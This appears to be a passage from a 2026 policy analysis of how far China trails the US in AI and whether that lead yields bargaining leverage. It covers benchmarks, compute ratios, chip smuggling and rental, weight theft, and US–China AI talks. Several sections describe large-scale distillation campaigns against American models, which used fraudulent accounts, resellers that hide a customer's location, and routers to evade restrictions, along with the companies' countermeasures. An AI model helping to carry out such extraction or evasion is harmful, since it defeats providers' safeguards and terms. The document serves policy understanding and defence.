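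Then, in July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this result with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index that month. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

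Even in July, K3 was well behind the best American models in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The evaluators also gave K3 41 flaws in a web browser's software to exploit. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20 cases.

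By November the best Chinese model was 18 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index, partly because a change in method had lowered the Chinese models' relative scores. Overall, released Chinese models were probably six to nine months behind at the end of 2026. They were further behind than R1 had been, but had become much more useful since then. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly.

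The measured lead also depends on the date of measurement. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. If each model was four months behind the frontier at release, the company would be ten months behind just before the next one. Moonshot now expects the interval between releases to grow to a year or more, according to a Reuters report retold in GSMinfo's *US restrictions and OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections have slowed AI model development in China* (2026, in Ukrainian). The gap just before each release would then be 16 months or more. Smaller updates and releases from other Chinese companies fill some of these intervals, but an advocate can still make the American lead look narrow or wide by choosing when to measure it.

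### Models that companies keep to themselves

Public estimates date a model from its release, but a company may use it internally for months beforehand. The true gap is the public gap plus the time the leader holds its models back, minus the time the follower does. An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that American companies often hold their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush to release theirs. The article therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would turn a public gap of seven months into a true gap of nine.

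The two-month correction is a personal estimate, and the right figure could change quickly. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release, showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that Britain's institute had seen. An index of publicly released models would leave it out. If American companies hold back dangerous models for longer, public estimates will understate their lead by more. But Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are beginning to keep their best models proprietary. If some of those models go unreleased, the American lead could be smaller than it looks.

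### What a lead in months is worth

One way to convert a lead in months into a difference in capability is to compare the length of the tasks each side's models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every *d* months, a leader *L* months ahead can complete tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as the follower can.

| Lead | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
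|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 16 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 256 times | 64 times | 11 times |

Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months covers anything from a threefold to a 256-fold difference in the length of tasks AI can complete, depending on how fast AI improves.

The same lead looks quite different on other measures. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, the eight-month lead that CAISI measured amounts to a fourfold difference in task length. In CAISI's statistical model, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro completes half the time. Neither number measures how much more an army or an economy could do with GPT-5.5 than with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

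In the earlier bargaining example, a lead of a few months was enough to make a threat believable if usable power doubled every four months and fighting did the leader little damage. But there is little reason to expect usable power to grow as fast as task length. The follower can often split a long task into shorter ones that its models can handle, with people checking the results. A model that completes a task half the time may also be too unreliable for uses such as controlling weapons.

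Power can also depend on one particular ability. To an attacker, taking control of a target in 20 of 41 cases rather than none matters more than any average score. A lead of a few months can therefore be very valuable in hacking, where the follower fails completely at some tasks, and nearly worthless in competition mathematics.

### Chips, energy and use

The American lead is much larger in computing power. Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis of product roadmaps that Anthropic cites. But roadmaps are only plans, and the comparison covers only two companies. Including the chips that Google and Amazon design would widen the gap, while including other Chinese chipmakers and the American chips that Chinese companies own, smuggle or rent would narrow it.

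The 16-to-one ratio mentioned at the start better reflects the computing power that developers can use. It comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, and compares the top companies in each country, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on the past relationship between computing power and capability, IFP estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power would add just over three months. The measured lead is about half the predicted 13 months, which IFP attributes to distillation.

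Individual chips differ by a similar amount. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations per second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. The gap in memory is smaller, as the Huawei chip has half as much and moves data to and from it about a fifth as fast. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model, so Huawei's chips may be less far behind at running models than their calculation speeds suggest.

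China leads in some of what a country needs to put AI to use. It is the world's largest manufacturer and generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Anthropic acknowledges that abundant, cheap energy is one of China's strengths. If Fearon is right about the importance of defense production, China's factories could offset part of its lag in AI models.

Chinese models are also cheaper, though by less than some comparisons suggest. On hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, Britain's institute put the cost per task at $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. But American companies sell cheap models too. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. Anthropic says businesses still use China's open-weight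 models less than the best closed ones, despite the low prices.

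## How AI leads shrink through copying, theft, publication and access to chips

American AI companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, but their lead is only about half as long as that ratio predicts, partly because following is easier than leading. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind someone else. Chinese companies can train on the outputs of American models, steal secrets, read research papers, hire experienced staff, and obtain chips that the United States tried to deny them. The lead would last longer if the United States could close some of these channels.

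### How distillation works

To distill a skill, a developer writes many prompts that require it, sends them to a stronger model, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce them. If the skill is coding, the developer can run tests to identify the best answers. The stronger model's owner had to find good solutions through long and expensive trial and error, but the developer gets finished examples for the price of a subscription.

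DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 shows how well a model can learn from another model's outputs. DeepSeek started with a model of 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model scored 47% on a mathematics competition after DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, while the same starting model scored 72.6% after training on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1.

Distillation is often legitimate. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that developers distill their own large models into smaller ones and that OpenAI offers its business customers tools for doing so. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all consider this a breach of their terms of service. Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that the practice is illegal, which suggests current law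 leaves some doubt.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. It accused three Chinese companies in February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and accused Alibaba in a June letter to two senators, described in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The September figures come from Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

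| Announced | Accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Not given | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so they shouldn't be added. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If 3,500 accounts made them all, each averaged about 850 a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock.

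OpenAI's complaint was about DeepSeek. According to a disclosure quoted by Just Security, DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from American models and used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Security Management reported that the White House promised in an April memo to share information about such campaigns with American companies and help them coordinate their defenses.

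In September the NSA, CISA and FBI jointly published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six Chinese companies and says they have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies bought access through "transfer stations", gray-market resellers that hide a customer's location.

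Outsiders can't check most of this, because the American companies hold the records. Alibaba did not respond to requests for comment from Reuters or Global Times. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls it a widely accepted technique. Both are right that distillation is widely used, but that doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts.

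Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written after visits to most of the leading Chinese labs, objects that Americans went from accusing three companies of distillation to accusing the entire country. By September, however, Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven companies.

### How many months distillation saves

The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank behind the 16-to-one ratio, estimates that distillation saves Chinese companies about 6.5 months. According to ChinaTalk, IFP based this estimate partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its own R1 model. Those experiments are a limited guide because DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning and was training much smaller models. A Chinese company that distills Claude sees less of the reasoning and wants a model nearly as good as Claude.

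The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that China's steady lag of a few months is a sign of distillation, since independent invention would be less regular. But the lag would also be steady if computing power grew at the same rate in both countries. The size of the lag is better evidence of distillation, because computing power alone predicts a longer lag.

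Beren (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, is more skeptical in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*. Beren thinks developers mostly use distilled data as a starting point and get the big gains afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems that a computer can check and learns from its successes. Chinese companies could also pay experts in China to write training data, but distillation is much cheaper. If Beren is right, losing access to American models would be expensive for Chinese companies but might set them back by less than 6.5 months.

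The benefit of distillation also varies by skill. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says it can be massive where a company lacks its own training process for a skill. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese companies have gained most in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from a MiniMax campaign focused on this skill.

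American companies have started hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures reduced the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to less than 1%.

Those are large reductions, but distillation doesn't need much data. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 99%, 1.5 million would remain, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used in its experiments. Hiding a model's reasoning also does less to prevent copying in coding, because the customer still sees the code and every action the model takes. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

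Companies can also give suspected distillers worse data. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies' advice includes secretly sending these users to weaker models. But if a company wrongly suspects a paying customer, that customer gets a worse product without knowing why.

### Stolen weights and stolen know-how

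A thief who copies a model's weights, the parameters of the finished model, gets the whole model without having to train it. RAND, in a 2024 report on protecting weights, defined five levels of security by the attackers that each should stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal gangs and disloyal employees.
4. Most operations by the world's leading cyber powers.
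5. The operations to which those powers give top priority.

RAND thought companies could not yet reach the fifth level, and that reaching it would take years of work, probably with government help. A determined Chinese or Russian operation might therefore succeed even against a careful company.

In 2022 and 2023, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than a thousand internal files to a personal account while he was building ties with Chinese startups. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. He pasted the text into a notes app and saved it as PDFs, which got it past Google's monitoring. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

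Stealing a model's weights moves a follower forward only once. Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead when the follower steals its best model, and the follower then advances at half the leader's pace. The lead drops to zero but is back to six months a year later. Stolen know-how can help with every later model. If it halved the computing power the follower needed, then under IFP's relationship between computing power and capability, each later model would arrive about three months sooner, until the stolen methods went out of date.

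The distinction isn't absolute, since a stolen model can help with research and its weights reveal some of its design. But the thief needs chips to run it, so a country with few chips would gain less from stealing it.

AI is also making espionage easier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected Russian spies who used Claude while stealing the complete development software for a drone's vision system. They then spent several days working out how the system was built, including its parts and suppliers. Historians have estimated how much time atomic spies saved Moscow, but there isn't yet enough public evidence to make a similar estimate for AI.

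### What DeepSeek copied, invented and paid for

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, a month later. Both relied heavily on published work. In 2017, Google researchers had described the basic design of today's language models and shown how to divide a model into many "experts" and use only a few at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

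DeepSeek also made real contributions. To save memory, it compressed the record that a model keeps of earlier text, and it found a better way to spread work evenly among the model's experts. It trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. Because export controls had left it with chips that had slower connections, it rewrote the software that moves data between them. Kyle Chan, testifying to a House committee, described later Chinese inventions, including a DeepSeek technique that reduces the computing needed to process long texts. Z.ai and other Chinese companies have adopted that technique.

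In September 2024, the American company OpenAI showed with o1 that models improve greatly when they learn to reason at length, but it published neither its method nor o1's full reasoning. Following that example, DeepSeek worked out its own method for R1 in about four months. It trained a first version, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct answers, without giving it worked examples of reasoning. R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

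This result suggests that distillation was not the main source of R1's reasoning, but it doesn't prove it. DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages it used to train V3 contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The American agencies go further and allege that DeepSeek ran organized campaigns to train both V3 and R1.

The famous cost figure of $5.6 million covers only one training run of DeepSeek's V3, about 57 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure leaves out earlier research, failed experiments and salaries. The American agencies object that it also leaves out the true cost of distilled data. Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000 by DeepSeek's count.

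DeepSeek had far more chips than it used for that run. In an interview with ChinaTalk soon after R1's release, Amodei cited an unconfirmed estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had about 50,000. Renting that many for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $876 million, although some were cheaper types.

Amodei also argued that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling fourfold each year. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, so on that trend a similar model would have cost about $9 million when V3 appeared 21 months later. V3 cost $5.6 million and was better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek was ahead of the trend, but by much less than a direct comparison of the two models' costs suggests.

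People carry ideas between companies too. In 2025, ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, to lead its basic AI research. But knowing how something works isn't enough to catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a follower still has to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader keeps improving. The follower also has to experiment to find out what works. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy everything.

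### Smuggled and rented chips

DeepSeek bought some of its chips legally. According to Amodei, it reportedly had about 10,000 Nvidia H100s, which must have reached it through smuggling or a shell company. It also had H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 American rules and Washington banned in 2023, and H20s, which were still legal. Amodei thought export controls could not stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips but could stop it from getting a million.

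Smuggling can still happen on a large scale. Anthropic cites a case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At $40,000 of server value per chip, those servers would have held more than 60,000 chips.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. This was legal for years because American export law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in Southeast Asian data centers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire recounts a White House claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

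The House voted 369–22 in January 2026 to restrict remote access, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. Global Times (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued rules on November 16 restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Three days later, Presidents Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for more coordination on AI safety.

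Rented chips give Washington better leverage than smuggled ones because, as Amodei pointed out, the owner can cut off access immediately. But the customer keeps any model it has already trained. Enforcement will depend on whether data centers can identify their real customers, since a Chinese company could rent through a front company in another country.

The effect on the lead could be modest even if enforcement works. Suppose Chinese companies rent half their computing power abroad and lose access to all of that half. The American advantage in computing power would rise from 16 to 32 times, which would eventually add about three months to the lead, according to IFP's relationship between the two. Milder restrictions would remove less computing power, and Chinese companies could replace part of what they lost with Chinese chips.

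### How far behind China would be without drafting

ChinaTalk's December 2026 article estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not draft. The second figure is the current gap plus the months that drafting saves China, most of which come from IFP's estimate for distillation.

IFP predicts a 13-month lead from the 16-to-one ratio, or about 3.25 months per doubling. It estimates that distillation removes half of that lead, leaving a gap of 6.5 months. Epoch measured a gap of seven months, which gives the estimate some support. But ChinaTalk's total of about 13 months comes from adding IFP's 6.5 months back to the measured gap, so it isn't independent evidence for IFP's prediction.

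The result is sensitive to the ratio. The table shows the result for other ratios at the same 3.25 months per doubling, assuming a measured gap of seven months.

| Effective American advantage in computing power | Predicted lead without drafting | Months that drafting must explain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| 11 times | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 16 times | 13 | 6 |
| 32 times | 16.3 | 9.3 |

If Chinese companies got twice as much out of each unit of computing power as American ones, the first row would apply and drafting would be worth less than three months. ChinaTalk doubts that they do, citing an argument by Epoch's Anson Ho that companies with more computing power can run more experiments and so should find at least as many efficiencies. Chan's examples show that Chinese companies invent things, but not that they invent more than American companies, which can also read the Chinese companies'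 papers.

Followers can also save money by waiting, because companies sell new datasets and practice tasks for AI models at high prices and then, months later, sell them much more cheaply and widely. ChinaTalk cites this, theft and gossip as reasons to think drafting is worth more than 6.5 months, but its total allows only about half a month for all three. Including the two months the article adds for unreleased models, China would be about 16 months behind without drafting.

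The longer lead would also take time to appear. scaling01 distinguishes between how long ago the leader had the follower's current abilities and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's. ChinaTalk's figures measure the first. If drafting ended tomorrow, Chinese companies would keep what they had already learned, so a seven-month gap would widen gradually. They would take 14 months to fall another seven months behind if they advanced at half the American pace, and 28 months at three-quarters of it. Washington would therefore have to close the channels a year or more before it wanted to bargain with the longer lead.

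### What could widen a lead

More computing power would widen the American lead, but with sharply diminishing returns. If each doubling adds 3.25 months, a 24-month lead, the top of Anthropic's range, would require about 170 times China's computing power even with no drafting. This is a rough estimate, because nobody has tested the relationship at such ratios. Anthropic expects a stronger effect because companies with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better methods. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports disagreement about how much computing power has mattered so far. Stanford's AI Index suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality, while others argue that better benchmark scores don't solve China's shortage of computing power.

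Secrecy could also help, because a model that nobody outside the company can use is much harder to distill. Moonshot expects longer intervals between releases, which suggests that American restrictions are starting to work. But a company that withholds its best models gives up revenue it needs to buy chips. Limited access doesn't fully protect a model either. In April, Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorized users had reached Mythos, and its September report mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models.

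AI that automates AI research could widen or shrink the lead, depending on who can use it. Suppose China is seven months behind when a new American model doubles the pace of research.

- If only American companies ever had such a model, the gap would grow by a month of progress, at the old pace, every month.
- If China built an equally good model seven months later, the gap would stay at seven months, although each month would now contain twice as much progress.
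- If Chinese companies could use the American model from the first day, the gap would shrink to three and a half months, because they would cover the same distance twice as fast.

Anthropic says Chinese companies already use American models to speed up their own research, and the last case is an extreme version of this. In practice, their research would probably speed up by less, because they would still have fewer chips for running experiments.

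## What the weaker side must believe, and what talks with China have yielded

A leader that keeps its best models secret protects them from copying, but also hides how far ahead it is. A follower decides whether to accept a deal based on what it thinks the leader can do, so a lead it doesn't know about gives the leader no leverage.

In the bargaining model, suppose A would win 80% of the time, but B can't see A's best AI models and puts A's chance at 50%. If fighting costs each side 0.1, A wants at least 0.7 of the prize and B won't concede more than 0.6. They can't reach a deal until B's estimate rises above 60%. ChinaTalk adds two months to its estimate of the American lead to account for unreleased models. If Chinese officials judge only by released models, those two months don't help American negotiators.

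Beijing also has to think the lead matters. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese are "not as AGI-pilled" as Americans. Scott Kennedy, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says the Chinese see several AI races, including one to use AI in factories and robots. A government that thinks this way could believe every American benchmark score and still see no reason to make concessions.

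### Showing a capability or hiding it

Armed forces have long faced this problem with capabilities that, unlike a new tank, work only while they are secret. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, and it kept quiet because the Soviets could have made them harder to find. The Soviets did so after a spy ring told them about the tracking, and the United States needed years to recover some of the ability it had lost. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use this case to show why such capabilities are hard to turn into political gains. A secret capability deters nobody, the rival may not believe a claim without proof, and proof helps the rival find a countermeasure.

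*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) finds that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could replace it and if they doubt that the rival can counter it. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a way to disrupt Soviet military communications in the early 1980s. The United States had no substitute for this capability, and the Soviets could easily have fixed the weakness, so it had a strong reason to keep the capability secret. By contrast, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defense communications. It had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defense forces were slow to change.

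A leading AI company expects to have a better model within months, so by this reasoning it loses little by showing what its current one can do. The software flaws that the model finds are more like the weakness in Soviet communications, because an attacker can use each one only until somebody fixes it. A government that wanted leverage from such a model would therefore demonstrate that the model can find flaws, but keep secret any that the government planned to exploit.

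Anthropic did something close to the first part in April 2026, when it let selected institutions use the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview to fix their software. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, likewise recommends revealing what weapons can do while hiding the technical details. The United States apparently did this in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked but fed them false information about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure.

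A rival may still doubt what it is shown. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says Beijing at first treated Mythos as American hype or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access.

Even a careful demonstration shows rivals what is possible, as OpenAI's o1 did for DeepSeek. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead, but Beijing, which has seen only released models, believes the lead is seven months. A demonstration would correct that belief, but if it also saved Chinese developers three months, the lead would shrink to six. The demonstration might help the United States get a deal that Beijing could carry out quickly, but it would weaken the American position in talks that lasted for years.

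China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests a more convincing kind of evidence. In exchange for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers would use Mythos, up to a set limit, to look for flaws in the software of selected Chinese companies. The companies could hardly dismiss a list of flaws in their own code as hype. But Beijing might well refuse to let an American company search the systems of some of its most important firms.

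Visible signs of strength can also mislead. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, whereas the better American ships stored missiles inside the hull. Kimi K3's win on a coding test in July 2026 was similarly misleading.

Convincing Beijing that it is far behind is risky. *Before parity* argues that the further behind China thinks it is, the more reason it has to sabotage American projects.

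### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI and authorized the talks that followed in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans came to discuss the danger of runaway AI. Four people who attended said the Chinese officials dismissed this as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which they saw as another attempt to hold China back. The talks produced neither a serious discussion of the risks nor relief from the controls.

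The American lead on Epoch AI's index peaked at 14 months that same month. If lead time alone gave the United States leverage, the Geneva talks should have gone better than any later meeting.

Sullivan's explanation is that Chinese officials view any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". A larger lead could easily strengthen this suspicion, because the leading side has more to gain from a freeze.

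In Lima, Peru, that November, Biden and Xi did agree that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to dismantle anything or admit inspectors. Sullivan valued the statement mainly as proof that the two governments could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but the administration didn't seem very interested.

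### After Mythos

The Trump administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Washington wanted a channel, but a senior official said its form was undecided. China's Foreign Ministry was more guarded and said before the visit that it had no specific information to release, Fudan University reported.

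After the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the governments had agreed to hold a dialogue. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, described China and the United States as "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The phrase doesn't suggest that either country is behind. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists results that include 200 Boeing aircraft and renewed access for American beef, but it doesn't mention AI.

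Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on September 20, during trade talks (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called it the countries' first AI dialogue, although the Geneva talks took place two years earlier under Biden. Roytburg reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that the United States proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xi's main requests that week included looser chip controls.

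When Xi visited Washington four days later, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. At the summit, they agreed to set up an incident channel but made no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using Trump's preferred term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

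Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that for a channel to work, both governments would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

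### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision AI makes, and not to let AI launch major military operations on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying this had nothing to do with competition. He also said American companies needed to stay ahead because that was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

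The understanding is broader than the one reached in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons, but vaguer. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much human involvement is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese account in Global Times says Xi called for AI in general to remain under human control, and doesn't mention military decisions.

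Trump announced on November 20 that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reported that he gave no details about the guardrails and did not say when the two governments would negotiate them.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs are the main unresolved issue for that meeting because the U.S.-China trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

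### Did the lead bring Beijing to the table?

The timing suggests that the lead helped. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Leaders of top Chinese AI companies had complained that they had too little computing power, and some had said they might never catch up.

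But Beijing had been willing to discuss an emergency channel in 2023, long before Mythos. Washington's position changed more in 2026. It had shown little interest in talks, then proposed the notification system itself. The American lead therefore probably doesn't explain China's acceptance, since China already supported the idea.

Shared alarm about AI explains more of this. Triolo, writing for DigiChina, says Mythos increased concern in Washington and Beijing about cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. When Trump announced the joint guardrails, he was also under pressure at home over technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

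Alarm and the American lead partly overlap as explanations for Beijing's support of the channel, though. Lee says Beijing worries that American companies will build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese telecom and logistics networks exposed. Beijing would have less reason to fear this if a Chinese company had built such a model first. If China catches up, Beijing's response could help tell the explanations apart. Its interest should fade if it supports the channel mainly because it feels exposed to better American models, but should last if it fears accidents, because more capable Chinese models could cause those too.

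Beijing may also be talking about AI to protect its trade and access to chips. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argues that Beijing's aims in May included buying time and heading off new tariffs and export controls. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". On this view, agreeing to broad principles about AI helps Xi stay on good terms with Trump and requires him to give up little.

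That would give Washington some leverage from its lead in chips, but perhaps not much. The United States already allows China to buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under license. Beijing slowed earlier purchases while officials debated whether the chips would make China too dependent, and Bessent said in November that there had been few orders. He thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind. If Beijing is reluctant to buy chips it needs and can get, an offer to sell a few more won't persuade it to limit its AI. It might respond differently to an offer of the best chips.

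Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and other commentators, by contrast, thought Washington wanted the September talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expected further American controls and thought these would only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. In Global Times, He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, says the United States must take concrete steps to deal with the "negative factors it has introduced". He sees the chip rules as an obstacle to better relations that Washington should remove.

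These statements reveal little about how far behind Chinese leaders think they are. State media would be unlikely to say that China agreed to talks because it was weak. But Beijing can also gain by exaggerating its weakness. According to the Los Angeles Times, it has won concessions in past negotiations by claiming to be behind the United States.

### Why there are no limits on development

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. VOA reported him as saying that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This fits the earlier example in which a follower six months behind turns down an offer because it would rather wait. China might respond differently if it thought the US lead was permanent.

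*Before parity* comes close to the opposite conclusion. It argues from the history of nuclear weapons that credible talks on controlling AI won't be possible until China has comparable capabilities. If so, a longer American lead would delay serious talks, and Washington should meanwhile pursue narrower agreements, such as a joint effort to keep the most dangerous models from nonstate actors.

The talks so far can't show whether an AI lead can force or induce a settlement, because Washington hasn't publicly asked Beijing to limit AI development. In Shenzhen, Trump still opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology. While several months ahead, the United States has obtained a dialogue, an agreement to build an incident channel and two principles about human control. Neither government has agreed to cancel a training run, hold back a model or let inspectors into a data center. Beijing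 might well have accepted the same terms if the two countries had been level in AI.

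## How long arms control agreements take to reach

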